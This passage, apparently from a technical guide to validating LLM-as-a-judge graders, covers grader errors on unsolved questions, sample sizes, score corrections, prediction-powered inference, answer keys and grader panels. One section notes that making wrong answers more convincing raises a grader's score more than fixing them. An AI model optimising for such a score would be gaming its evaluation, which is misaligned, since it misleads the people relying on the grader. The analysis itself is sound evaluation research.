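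Logistic regression can separate the effect of the grader's competence from that of the answer's correctness. For each answer, let U be 1 if the grader failed to solve the question and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if the candidate's answer is wrong. The model is

log odds of a grading error = b₀ + b₁U + b₂W + b₃UW + v

The coefficient b₁ measures how much more often the grader rejects correct answers when it can't solve the question. The interaction b₃ shows whether the grader's inability to solve a question increases false acceptances by a larger factor than false rejections. The last term, v, is a random effect with one value per question, which accounts for whatever makes all the answers to that question easier or harder to grade.

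Without W or v, the odds of an error are 6 to 114 on solved questions and 20 to 60 on unsolved ones, an odds ratio of 6.3. Adding W reduces the ratio to 3.6, with an interval of about 1.2 to 11 whether or not the standard errors allow for clustering. The ratio falls because the unsolved group has more wrong answers, which this grader misjudges more often than right ones in both groups. If the grader's error rates for right and wrong answers were the same on unsolved questions as on solved ones, its agreement on unsolved questions would be 91.7%. The different mix of answers therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 20-point gap in agreement, and higher error rates account for the other 17.

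The interaction is too uncertain to interpret. The odds of a false rejection are 3.2 times as high on questions the grader fails to solve as on those it solves, and the odds of a false acceptance are 3.9 times as high. The interaction is the ratio of these two odds ratios, 1.2. Its interval runs from 0.12 to 12 even before allowing for clustering, because the estimate depends on just five false rejections and on three false acceptances in the solved group.

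The random effect changes the meaning of the coefficients as well as their precision. The ratio of 3.6 is an average over easy and hard questions, whereas a model with v compares questions that are otherwise equally easy to grade. If v had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same data would give a ratio of about 5.6. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used such a model, with a random effect for each item, to analyse whether language models' judgments were correct. Standard software can fit the model, but with 20 unsolved questions the estimate of v's spread would be rough.

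*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a broader set of regression models for graders. These regressions can include the candidate model, answer length and the grader's identity. A term for each combination of grader and question shows where particular graders differ from the rest.

An average effect in a regression can also hide differences between graders. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) modelled cases where a grader could overrate an answer, with random effects for graders and items. The average effect of grading one's own answer was indistinguishable from zero, partly because some graders favoured their own answers and others were harsher on them. A study with several graders should therefore let the effect of failing to solve a question vary by grader.

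### How many answers people need to label

The number of answers needed in each group depends mostly on the size of the gap. If ā is the average of the two agreement rates, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap when each group contains

n = [1.96√(2ā(1 − ā)) + 0.84√(a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂))]² / (a₁ − a₂)²

independent answers. For 95% against 75%, this comes to 49. In a random sample where one answer in ten belongs to an unsolved question, it takes about 490 answers to get 49 from that group:

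| Agreement on solved questions | Agreement on unsolved questions | Answers per group | Random sample with one in ten unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 18 | 180 |
| 95% | 75% | 49 | 490 |
| 95% | 85% | 141 | 1,410 |
| 95% | 90% | 435 | 4,350 |

The last column somewhat overstates the sample size needed. A random sample of 490 would contain 441 answers to solved questions, far more than needed, and the extra answers partly make up for a smaller unsolved group. About 38 answers to unsolved questions would then be enough, which requires a random sample of about 380.

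Oversampling reduces the labeling much more. A team with an answer key can sort the questions into solved and unsolved before anyone labels an answer. The team then picks 49 answers to solved questions and 49 to unsolved ones, so people label 98 answers instead of 490.

The team then has to reweight the overall figure by each group's share of the questions. Averaging the 98 verdicts would give 85% agreement, but the correct estimate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. Its margin of error is 5.6 points, compared with 5.1 for a random sample of 98 and 2.3 for one of 490. Oversampling is a very good way to measure the gap, though it measures overall agreement slightly less precisely than random sampling with the same number of labels.

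With answers clustered four to a question and the design effect of 1.87, a group needs 92 answers from 23 questions to match 49 independent answers. It is better to label one answer to each of 49 questions if labelling is most of the work, but several answers per question are worth having if questions are scarce or hard to write.

Comparing false acceptance rates takes more data because only wrong answers count. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 10% requires 62 independent wrong answers in each group, and the solved group usually has too few. If a quarter of the answers to solved questions are wrong, a team would have to label 248 answers to find 62 wrong ones. The example has only 30 wrong answers to solved questions, so its 20-point gap in false acceptance is inconclusive, with an interval from −1 to 41 points after correcting for clustering.

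*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out how to divide labels between correct and wrong answers when the aim is a precise estimate of a candidate model's score. If p is the share of answers the grader accepts, the best number of wrong answers for each correct one is approximately

(1/p − 1) × √(false acceptance rate / false rejection rate)

For the grader in the example, p is 0.63 and the overall error rates are 23.3% and 4.5%, so the team should label about 1.3 wrong answers for each correct one. The team can estimate the error rates from a small pilot sample.

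### Groups chosen after seeing the results

The tests above are valid only if the researchers chose the groups without looking at the grader's errors. A team that tries several cutoffs for "solved" and reports the one with the largest gap will exaggerate that gap. Selecting items by human disagreement similarly exaggerated the graders' advantage over people in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*.

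Automated searches for weak subgroups make the problem worse. A program can sort answers by subject, length, wording and every combination of these, then report the group with the lowest agreement. Suppose it checks 200 separate groups of 25 independent answers each, and the grader's true agreement is 87% in all of them. The chance that at least one group shows 68% agreement or less is about 90%.

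The simplest protection against chance findings is to search half of the questions for a subgroup with poor agreement, then test that subgroup on the other half. All answers to a question must go in the same half, because otherwise a shared mistake could appear in both. When there are too few questions to divide, a permutation test can account for the search. It randomly shuffles the grading errors among questions many times, keeping the errors on each question together, and repeats the whole search after each shuffle. A subgroup is convincing only if its agreement is worse than that of the worst subgroup in nearly every shuffle.

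Planned comparisons need a correction too if there are many of them. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Suppose a team compares agreement in five subjects with agreement elsewhere and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant. Three common corrections give different answers:

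- Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so only one result remains significant.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two results remain.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that passes and keeps it along with all the smaller ones, which leaves four.

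Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm's is never less powerful, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. This suits a search for weak spots that someone will check later. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method within each table of results.

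*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) studied whether clearer grading instructions improve agreement. It used Holm's method for its nine planned tests and kept an exploratory comparison separate. It also counted a change in agreement between graders as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha moved by at least 0.05, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large study.

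### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result in a small group of questions is very weak evidence that the grader is equally good on that group. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 95 of 100 answers to solved questions and 8 of 10 answers to unsolved ones. An exact test gives p = 0.12, so the 15-point gap is not significant. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 46 points, so the data are compatible both with no gap and with one large enough to make the grader useless on unsolved questions. Even if the grader had matched people on all ten unsolved answers, its true error rate on such questions could plausibly be as high as 26%.

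Xu and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from a nonsignificant result. In one of their examples, two methods of detecting coronavirus antibodies had an AC1 of 0.67 for one type of antibody and 0.22 for another, with 17 patients in each group. None of their tests found a significant difference, so they concluded that the groups could be merged, with a common AC1 of 0.45. But in Honda and Ohyama's simulations, the score test detected a difference between AC1 values of 0.3 and 0.7 only about 30% of the time with 20 items per group, compared with about 84% of the time with 80 per group.

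To show that agreement is nearly equal in the two groups, a team has to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If true agreement is 95% in both groups and the limit is 5 points either way, the team needs about 325 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of showing this with the usual 90% interval. That is more than six times the number needed to detect a 20-point gap.

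The limit should be in percentage points, or at least translated into them. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default of ±0.18 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. This is about 4.5 points for a grader that gets half its answers wrong, but less than 1 point for one that gets 5% wrong. Few validation studies could show that a difference is that small.

### A model reporting table

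A reader needs the counts and intervals for each group to judge whether a gap is large, small or just poorly measured. The text beside the table should state how many times the grader attempted each question, what counted as solved, whether the team set that rule before seeing the verdicts, and how many other groups it examined. For the 50-question example, the table would look like this, with intervals that allow for several answers to the same question:

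| | All | Solved | Unsolved | Solved minus unsolved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 30 | 20 | |
| Answers | 200 | 120 | 80 | |
| Correct answers | 110 (55%) | 90 (75%) | 20 (25%) | |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 95% | 75% | 20 points (6 to 34) |
| False acceptance rate | 21/90 (23%) | 3/30 (10%) | 18/60 (30%) | −20 points (−41 to 1) |
| False rejection rate | 5/110 (5%) | 3/90 (3%) | 2/20 (10%) | −7 points (−21 to 7) |
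| Kappa | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.39 (0.16 to 0.63) |
| AC1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.38 (0.10 to 0.66) |

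## What hidden grading errors do to benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the share of a model's answers that the grader accepts. Errors on questions the grader can't solve distort that share, and they distort it differently for different models. Suppose a grader can solve 80% of the questions in a test. On those, it accepts 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On the other 20%, it accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Two candidate models take the test:

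| | Correct on solved questions | Correct on unsolved questions | True score | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 82.0% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 86% | 84.4% |

The grader accepts 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 87.8% of each model's answers to solved questions. On unsolved questions, it accepts 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 59% of A's answers and 71% of B's. The weighted averages are 82.0% for A and 84.4% for B, so B's true lead of 8 points shrinks to 2.4. With 500 questions and independent results for the two models, the true lead is more than three standard errors and the reported lead is about one.

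A validation study would give little warning, because the grader agrees with the human labels on 89% of A's answers and 92% of B's.

### Progress that the grader barely registers

As in the earlier ranking example, grading errors shrink the measured gap between two models. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the true acceptance rate (the share of correct answers accepted) minus the false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect answers accepted). That factor is 0.92 on questions the grader solved but 0.30 on those it didn't, where B has all of its advantage.

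These errors affect stronger candidates most. Such candidates have little left to gain on the easier questions, so most of their remaining progress has to come on the hard ones, where the grader registers less than a third of it.

The ranking can even reverse. A third model that is right on 94% of solved questions and 30% of unsolved ones has a true score of 81.2%, below B's 86%, but the grader gives it 85.0%, slightly more than it gives B.

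Graders that rely on their own answers, as in the hidden-solver model, can do more damage because they underrate models better than themselves. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove an extreme case for questions with two options. If every candidate is right wherever the grader is, and on some other questions too, the grader ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Suppose the grader is right on 80% of questions, and two such candidates score 85% and 95%. When the grader and a candidate are both wrong, their answers match because there is only one wrong option, so the grader accepts the candidate's answer. It therefore accepts 80% + 15% = 95% of the first candidate's answers and 80% + 5% = 85% of the second's.

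The effect is usually milder in practice because real candidates are not strictly better. On MMLU, an older four-option knowledge test, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of the ten leading models was badly scrambled but not reversed.

They also calculate that, with 90% agreement, two models have to be more than 20 points apart to guarantee the right order, because each model's reported score can be up to 10 points too high or too low.

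### The standard correction

If the grader's error rates are known, we can work backwards from the reported score. With T for the true acceptance rate, F for the false acceptance rate and s for the true score, the earlier formula for the share of answers a grader accepts becomes p = Ts + F(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = (p − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends using it for automated graders and estimating T and F from a sample of human-labelled answers.

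Suppose people label a large sample of A's answers, without splitting them by whether the grader solved the question, and find T = 95.69% and F = 33.64%. The correction then gives (82.04 − 33.64) / (95.69 − 33.64) = 78.0%, which is A's true score. To save on labels, the team uses the same rates for B and gets (84.44 − 33.64) / (95.69 − 33.64) = 81.9%. B's true score is 86%, so the correction has increased the error from 1.6 points too low to 4.1 points too low.

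The grader treats the two models identically within each group of questions, but the pooled rates also depend on how each model's correct and wrong answers are spread over the groups:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers that are to unsolved questions | 8% | 16% |
| Share of wrong answers that are to unsolved questions | 64% | 43% |
| Pooled true acceptance rate | 95.7% | 94.2% |
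| Pooled false acceptance rate | 33.6% | 24.3% |

Fewer of B's wrong answers are on questions where the grader is lenient, so the grader accepts a smaller share of B's wrong answers than of A's. More of B's correct answers are on questions where the grader is unreliable, so it rejects a larger share of B's correct answers. Correcting B's score with the grader's error rates on A therefore subtracts too much for false acceptances and adds back too little for false rejections. These two errors contribute about equally to the 4.1 points.

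Correcting each group separately recovers the right score. For B, this gives (87.8 − 5) / (97 − 5) = 90% on solved questions and (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 70% on unsolved ones. The weighted average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

The pooled correction does not always penalise the stronger model. A model with a true score of 86%, from getting every solved question and 30% of the unsolved ones right, would have a corrected score of 89.9%. Two models with the same true score can end up 8 points apart after correction, depending on which questions they got right.

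Correcting by group still assumes that the grader's error rates within a group are the same for every candidate. These rates may differ, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. If the grader accepted 70% of B's wrong answers to unsolved questions instead of 50%, the correction would put B at 90% on those questions and 90% overall. The correction divides by 0.30, which more than triples any error in the reported rate. Splitting by competence removes one reason for error rates to differ between models, but a team still needs some labels from each model to check for other reasons.

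### A real comparison that the correction made worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the same grader error rates are applied to two real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. The grader saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed, so it had to work through the problem itself and decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler estimated the grader's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then applied them to both models on the rest.

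With Mistral Large as the grader, these are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Subject | True lead | Raw grader | Correction with Qwen's error rates | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

(The last column uses labels from both models, with a method explained below.) In biology, the correction put Gemma 3's score at 24% when it was 77%. The grader accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted well over half of both models' wrong answers. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, accepted exactly the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, 74.6%. This suggests that Gemma 3's lower acceptance rate came from something in its answers, perhaps missing reasoning, rather than from a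 quirk of one grader.

The mathematics result is more worrying in practice because the usual check would probably have missed the problem. The difference between T and F was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the gap between these two differences included zero. But the correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied.

The gap between two models' raw scores is sometimes accurate by luck. In law, the grader Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so the raw lead of 2.5 points was almost the same as the true lead of 2.6.

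Fiedler recommends reporting T − F separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before using the same error rates for different models. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but the mathematics result shows that a small one is not enough to justify sharing them. Fiedler did not separate the questions the grader could solve from those it could not, so the study shows that error rates vary between models but not how much of the variation comes from hard questions.

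### Combining a few human labels with many automated verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating error rates altogether. People label a random sample of the candidate's own answers, the grader marks all of them, and the estimate is

grader's score on all answers + average of (human label − grader's verdict) on the labelled answers

The grader gives model B a score of 84.4%. In a large labelled sample, people would mark B's answers correct 1.6 percentage points more often than the grader, so the corrected estimate is 86%. This estimate is right on average, whatever errors the grader makes and whichever questions they affect, because the sample measures their net effect on B's score.

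A poor grader can still make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

human average + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on labelled answers)

If the grader happens to rate the labelled answers higher than usual, the human average is probably too high as well, and the second term lowers it. A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts. For B, the best weight is 0.64.

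*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies this method separately to each group of questions and weights the results by group size. Each group gets its own λ. In the example, the best λ is 0.77 for solved questions and 0.31 for unsolved ones, so the estimate relies more on the grader for the questions it grades well.

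The following table compares the methods for model B, with 200 human labels and an unlimited number of automated verdicts. The last column gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a grader:

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.8 points | 200 |
| Standard correction, using B's own error rates | ±5.3 | 160 |
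| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.0 | 290 |
| PPI++, best λ | ±3.6 | 360 |
| Separate λ for each group, labels in proportion to group size | ±3.4 | 410 |
| Separate λ for each group, labels divided optimally | ±3.0 | 510 |

The standard correction gives a less precise score than the labelled sample alone. It uses the sample only to estimate T and F, ignoring its direct evidence about B's score, and then magnifies the uncertainty by dividing by T − F. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same problem with real graders. It tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None would have made the corrected score more precise than using the same labels for human evaluation alone.

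The standard correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference: it remains valid if the labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers than the test does, provided that T and F stay the same. Labels for prediction-powered inference therefore have to come from the same model and the same mix of questions as the score.

The optimal division in the last row assigns 40% of the labels to the unsolved questions, which make up only 20% of the test. When combined with the grader's verdicts, 100 human labels are as informative as about 350 human labels alone on solved questions, but only 110 on unsolved questions, where the grader adds almost nothing.

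A team can get much of this gain without a formula. With a yes-or-no grader, it can sort the answers into accepted and rejected piles, have people label the same fraction of each, and then average the human labels in each pile and weight the two averages by pile size. In a large test, this is exactly as precise as PPI++ with the best λ.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, confirm that the two approaches mostly use the same information. They sorted answers into ten bins by the grader's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. With a quarter of the answers labelled, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3% in their main tests on human preference data. Sampling some bins more heavily helped in some cases, but made the estimates worse when the grader was confident about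 answers on which human verdicts varied. They also found that a method with smaller errors on individual scores was not always better at picking the best system, since a ranking depends on errors in the differences between scores.

### Limiting the grader's error rates to plausible values

When labels are scarce, a team can accept a little bias in return for less noise. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by estimating the candidate's score and the grader's two error rates together:

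1. From the labelled answers, calculate a range for each error rate that contains the true value with 75% probability, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely.
2. Write down the probability of all the observed human labels and automated verdicts, given a candidate score and two error rates.
3. Find the score and error rates that maximise this probability while keeping both error rates inside their ranges.

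If people label 44 answers as wrong and the grader accepted 15 of them, the range for the false acceptance rate is about 27% to 43%. More labels narrow the range. About a quarter of such ranges don't contain the true rate, which causes the bias.

Shen and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simpler version that fixes each error rate at a single value. If that value is slightly wrong, more data reduces the noise but not the resulting bias. The constrained method is therefore more accurate with small samples, but the unconstrained one eventually becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

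In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly equivalent to having 10% more labels. A version with separate ranges for groups of answers reduced it by up to about 30%, equivalent to some 40% more labels. This version grouped answers by the grader's confidence, so it would not separate out questions on which the grader is confidently wrong. In the main experiments, the graders were also much larger than the models they graded (8 billion parameters versus 0.5 billion, and 70 billion versus 7 billion), so the gains may be smaller for a candidate as strong as the grader.

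### Why a weaker grader saves at most half the labels

There is a ceiling on what unbiased methods can achieve when the candidate is at least as good as the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that no such method can then save more than half of the human labels, no matter how many automated verdicts it uses. The theorem has four conditions:

- Human labels and the grader's verdicts are both yes or no.
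- People label a random sample of the candidate's answers.
- The method is unbiased for any error rates the grader might have, and does not model how they vary from question to question.
- The grader's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% and no higher than the candidate's true score.

The last condition compares how well the grader judges with how well the candidate answers. On two-option questions, where the grader judges by its own answer, agreement equals the grader's accuracy. The comparison is looser on other tasks.

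The proof first shows that no unbiased method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. If r is the correlation between verdicts and human labels, n human labels combined with the verdicts give at most the precision of n / (1 − r²) human labels used alone. The proof then shows that r² cannot exceed one half under the conditions above.

Dorner and colleagues explain why in a shorter argument for graders that give graded scores. Let h be the probability that an answer is correct given the grader's verdict. The uncertainty left for people to resolve is the average of h(1 − h). Suppose we guess each human label from the verdict alone, choosing "correct" with probability h. Each guess is wrong with probability 2h(1 − h), so the remaining uncertainty is half the error rate of these guesses.

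If the candidate's true score is b, the theorem's conditions imply that the guesses are wrong at least as often as the candidate, which is 1 − b of the time. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, compared with b(1 − b) before we saw any verdicts. The ratio of remaining to initial uncertainty is at least 1/(2b), which is never less than one half, so the verdicts can remove at most half of the uncertainty. For a candidate that is right 90% of the time, the limit is slightly stricter, so 100 labels with the verdicts are as informative as at most 180 labels without them.

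A grader that agrees with people on most answers can still miss most of a very accurate candidate's mistakes, because the candidate may be wrong as rarely as the grader is. If a candidate answers 90% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

In tests, graders often reduce the number of labels needed by much less than the ceiling allows. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as graders on MMLU and MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the graders never more than doubled the effective number of labels, except when strong graders marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was also less than twofold in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When Claude graded GPT-4, the gain was more than twofold in six subjects.

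The grader in the two-model example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since it agrees with people on 92% of B's answers and B is right on only 86%. It still gains a factor of only 1.8 when the questions aren't split. On the unsolved questions alone, the grader agrees with people on 71% of B's answers and B is right on 70%, which almost meets the conditions, and the factor is 1.1.

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, when the candidate is much weaker than the grader, or when the method is biased, like the one by Shen and colleagues. They show that if the grader's error rates were known exactly, more automated verdicts would keep improving the estimate indefinitely. Human labels are needed mainly to learn how the grader errs on the particular model being tested, and old error rates are least reliable for a new model that solves questions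 the grader can't.

### When the grader decides which changes to keep

Grading errors can do more harm when the grader's scores are used to improve a system. In the two-model example, answering another 40% of the unsolved questions correctly raises a model's reported score by 2.4 points. Making A's wrong answers to those questions more convincing, so that the grader accepts 80% of them instead of 50%, would raise A's score by 4.2 points without correcting any of them. Optimising for the score alone would therefore favour the second change.

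*Competence, Not Accuracy* tested grader-controlled improvement in the small trial described earlier, in which a system repeatedly revised an agent's written instructions. On research mathematics, it compared three ways of deciding which revisions to keep:

| Decision made by | Final score | Harmful revisions accepted | Useful revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against the answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
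| Automated grader | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The grader's within-question AUC was 0.425, slightly worse than guessing. The two runs that used it ended at 0.225 and 0.250, while the random runs ended at 0.325 and 0.375. The paper interprets this as evidence that a misleading grader can do harm by steering the system away from improvements.

The error rates suggest that luck explains part of the difference. If a decision-maker has no information, the share of harmful revisions it accepts and the share of useful ones it rejects should add up to about 100%. The grader's shares do, so it did no better than chance. The shares for the random choices add up to only 50%, which is better than chance should produce. With two runs per method, that luck could account for much of the gap. Choosing with the answer key also barely beat random choice, so there was little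 room for improvement.

The trial therefore suggests that the grader was no use for choosing revisions on questions it mostly could not solve, but it is only weak evidence that a grader is worse than chance at this task. A system that keeps half of the harmful revisions carries them into the next round.

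## What answer keys, panels of graders and human review can repair

The most direct way to repair a grader that can't solve a question is to give it the answer. With a reference, the grader can compare a response of $3,000 with the correct figure of $7,875 instead of calculating the cost of nine months of the telephone lease itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that on questions the grader couldn't solve, human-written references raised agreement far more than the grader's own answers did. Research from 2026 mostly supports this finding, though the gains vary a great deal.

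Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested six graders on plans by AI agents, which had to choose functions ("tools") from a list and call them in the right order. Each grader scored a plan on four aspects, such as whether it used the right tools, with and without a reference plan. To make a task harder, the researchers reworded the request more vaguely and left the reference plan unchanged. These are the agreement rates for plans by SmolLM3-3B, the smallest candidate model:

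| Grader | Easy, no reference | Easy, reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.6% | 81.1% | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| Average of all six | 86.5% | 86.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

On average, showing graders the reference plan made almost no difference on easy tasks but added 5.5 points on hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it added 2.9 points on easy tasks and 8.1 on hard ones. These figures measure agreement with a program, not with people. The program compares each plan with the same reference plan that the grader sees, and gives partial credit.

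The reference may have helped largely by making graders less generous. Without a reference, graders were told to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, average agreement on the hard SmolLM3-3B tasks rose to 76.2%, the same as with the reference. The new wording and the reference also gave nearly equal averages for the other four candidate models. However, equal averages don't prove that the graders caught the same mistakes.

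Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the same tendency in three languages. They first measured how well each grader knew the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer.

References lowered average agreement for two of the strongest graders in *AgentJudgeBench*, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues attribute the drop to the graders penalising plans that would work but call the tools in a different order. The program also penalises a different order, so the graders must have been even stricter.

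How a grader uses a reference depends on its instructions. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models on five sets of answers. Average accuracy was 72.3% without a reference and 79.1% with one prompt that included a reference, and weaker graders gained most. Two other prompts that included a reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. However, *Judging Against the Reference* found that common changes to the prompt did not stop graders from disregarding a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training.

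### Why graders that share a key agree with each other

With a good answer key, the choice among the strongest current graders matters little. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles whose answers they already know. If a model's answer did not match the reference answer word for word, a grader compared the two and was told not to solve the puzzle itself. Three graders, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, marked the same 1,540 answers. Each pair of graders agreed on 95% to 97% of them, and switching graders changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

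Agreement among the three graders shows that they are consistent, but not that they are correct. All three saw the same puzzle, reference answer and full solution, so if the reference is wrong, graders that follow it will all reject a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of them estimates that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. A model that finds a valid alternative will probably get three rejections, which count as perfect agreement.

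Changing the references made more difference than changing the grader. Sharma and colleagues originally used the first hidden passage of each accepted solution as the reference. For one puzzle, that passage was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", a step towards the answer, TRON. A check of 50 such references found five wrong. Replacing the references with ones that a language model extracted from the full solutions changed models' scores by up to 2.8 points. The stronger models' scores fell, because the incomplete references had let the grader accept partial answers to puzzles with several parts.

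Even a good key doesn't make every grader reliable. Llama 3.1 8B was 14 points more lenient than the main grader, Claude Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

### When the key is incomplete

Suppose a question asks for a country that borders Chad, and the key lists only Niger. A grader that follows the key will reject "Sudan", which is also right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often such errors occur in EVOUNA, a collection of factual questions with answers from five AI systems. Two people checked the facts in 400 answers without seeing the key. By their estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks wrong are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong. At those rates, a model with a reported score of 70% would be right about 76% of the time.

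Language models that see only the key inherit its gaps. In earlier tests on 624 answers, such a grader wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted five. Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that treats a match with the key as good evidence and a mismatch as an open question:

1. Search Wikipedia using only the question, and write a short note of the relevant facts. The candidate's answer plays no part in the search, so it can't influence which facts turn up.
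2. Accept an answer that matches the key, unless it also contains a serious factual error.
3. If the answer doesn't match, check it against the note.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter either, fall back on the grader's own knowledge and give a less confident score.

The new method cut the average error on correct answers to 0.082, from 0.198 for the best grader that used only the key, on a scale where 1 means rejecting all of them. But the average error on wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. The new method therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about 28% of the answers are correct. Where candidates fail most questions, a grader that uses only the key might still do better. The fourth step also brings back the original problem, because the grader then has to be able to answer the question itself.

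A grader can also apply an adequate answer key too literally. The strict grader in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes rejected answers that were less specific than the official one but consistent with it, though a person would have accepted them.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes a simple test of whether graders use the key sensibly. For each case, the graders also mark the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A working grader should give the first a high score and the other two low scores. This test can identify a grader that ignores the key, but it can't reveal that the key omits a valid solution.

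### Panels of graders and shared errors

A panel of graders can decide by majority vote without an answer key. If three graders each judge 80% of answers correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on questions the graders can't solve, each might be right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they accept plausible mistakes. If their errors are still independent, the majority is then right only about 35% of the time. Voting amplifies the graders' usual tendency, whether right or wrong, so it can make verdicts worse on the questions that need repair.

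Errors are rarely independent either. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. This is the number of graders divided by the design effect used earlier for several answers to one question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine graders, which makes them worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. Adding more graders of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

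Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing models from different families did not by itself make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

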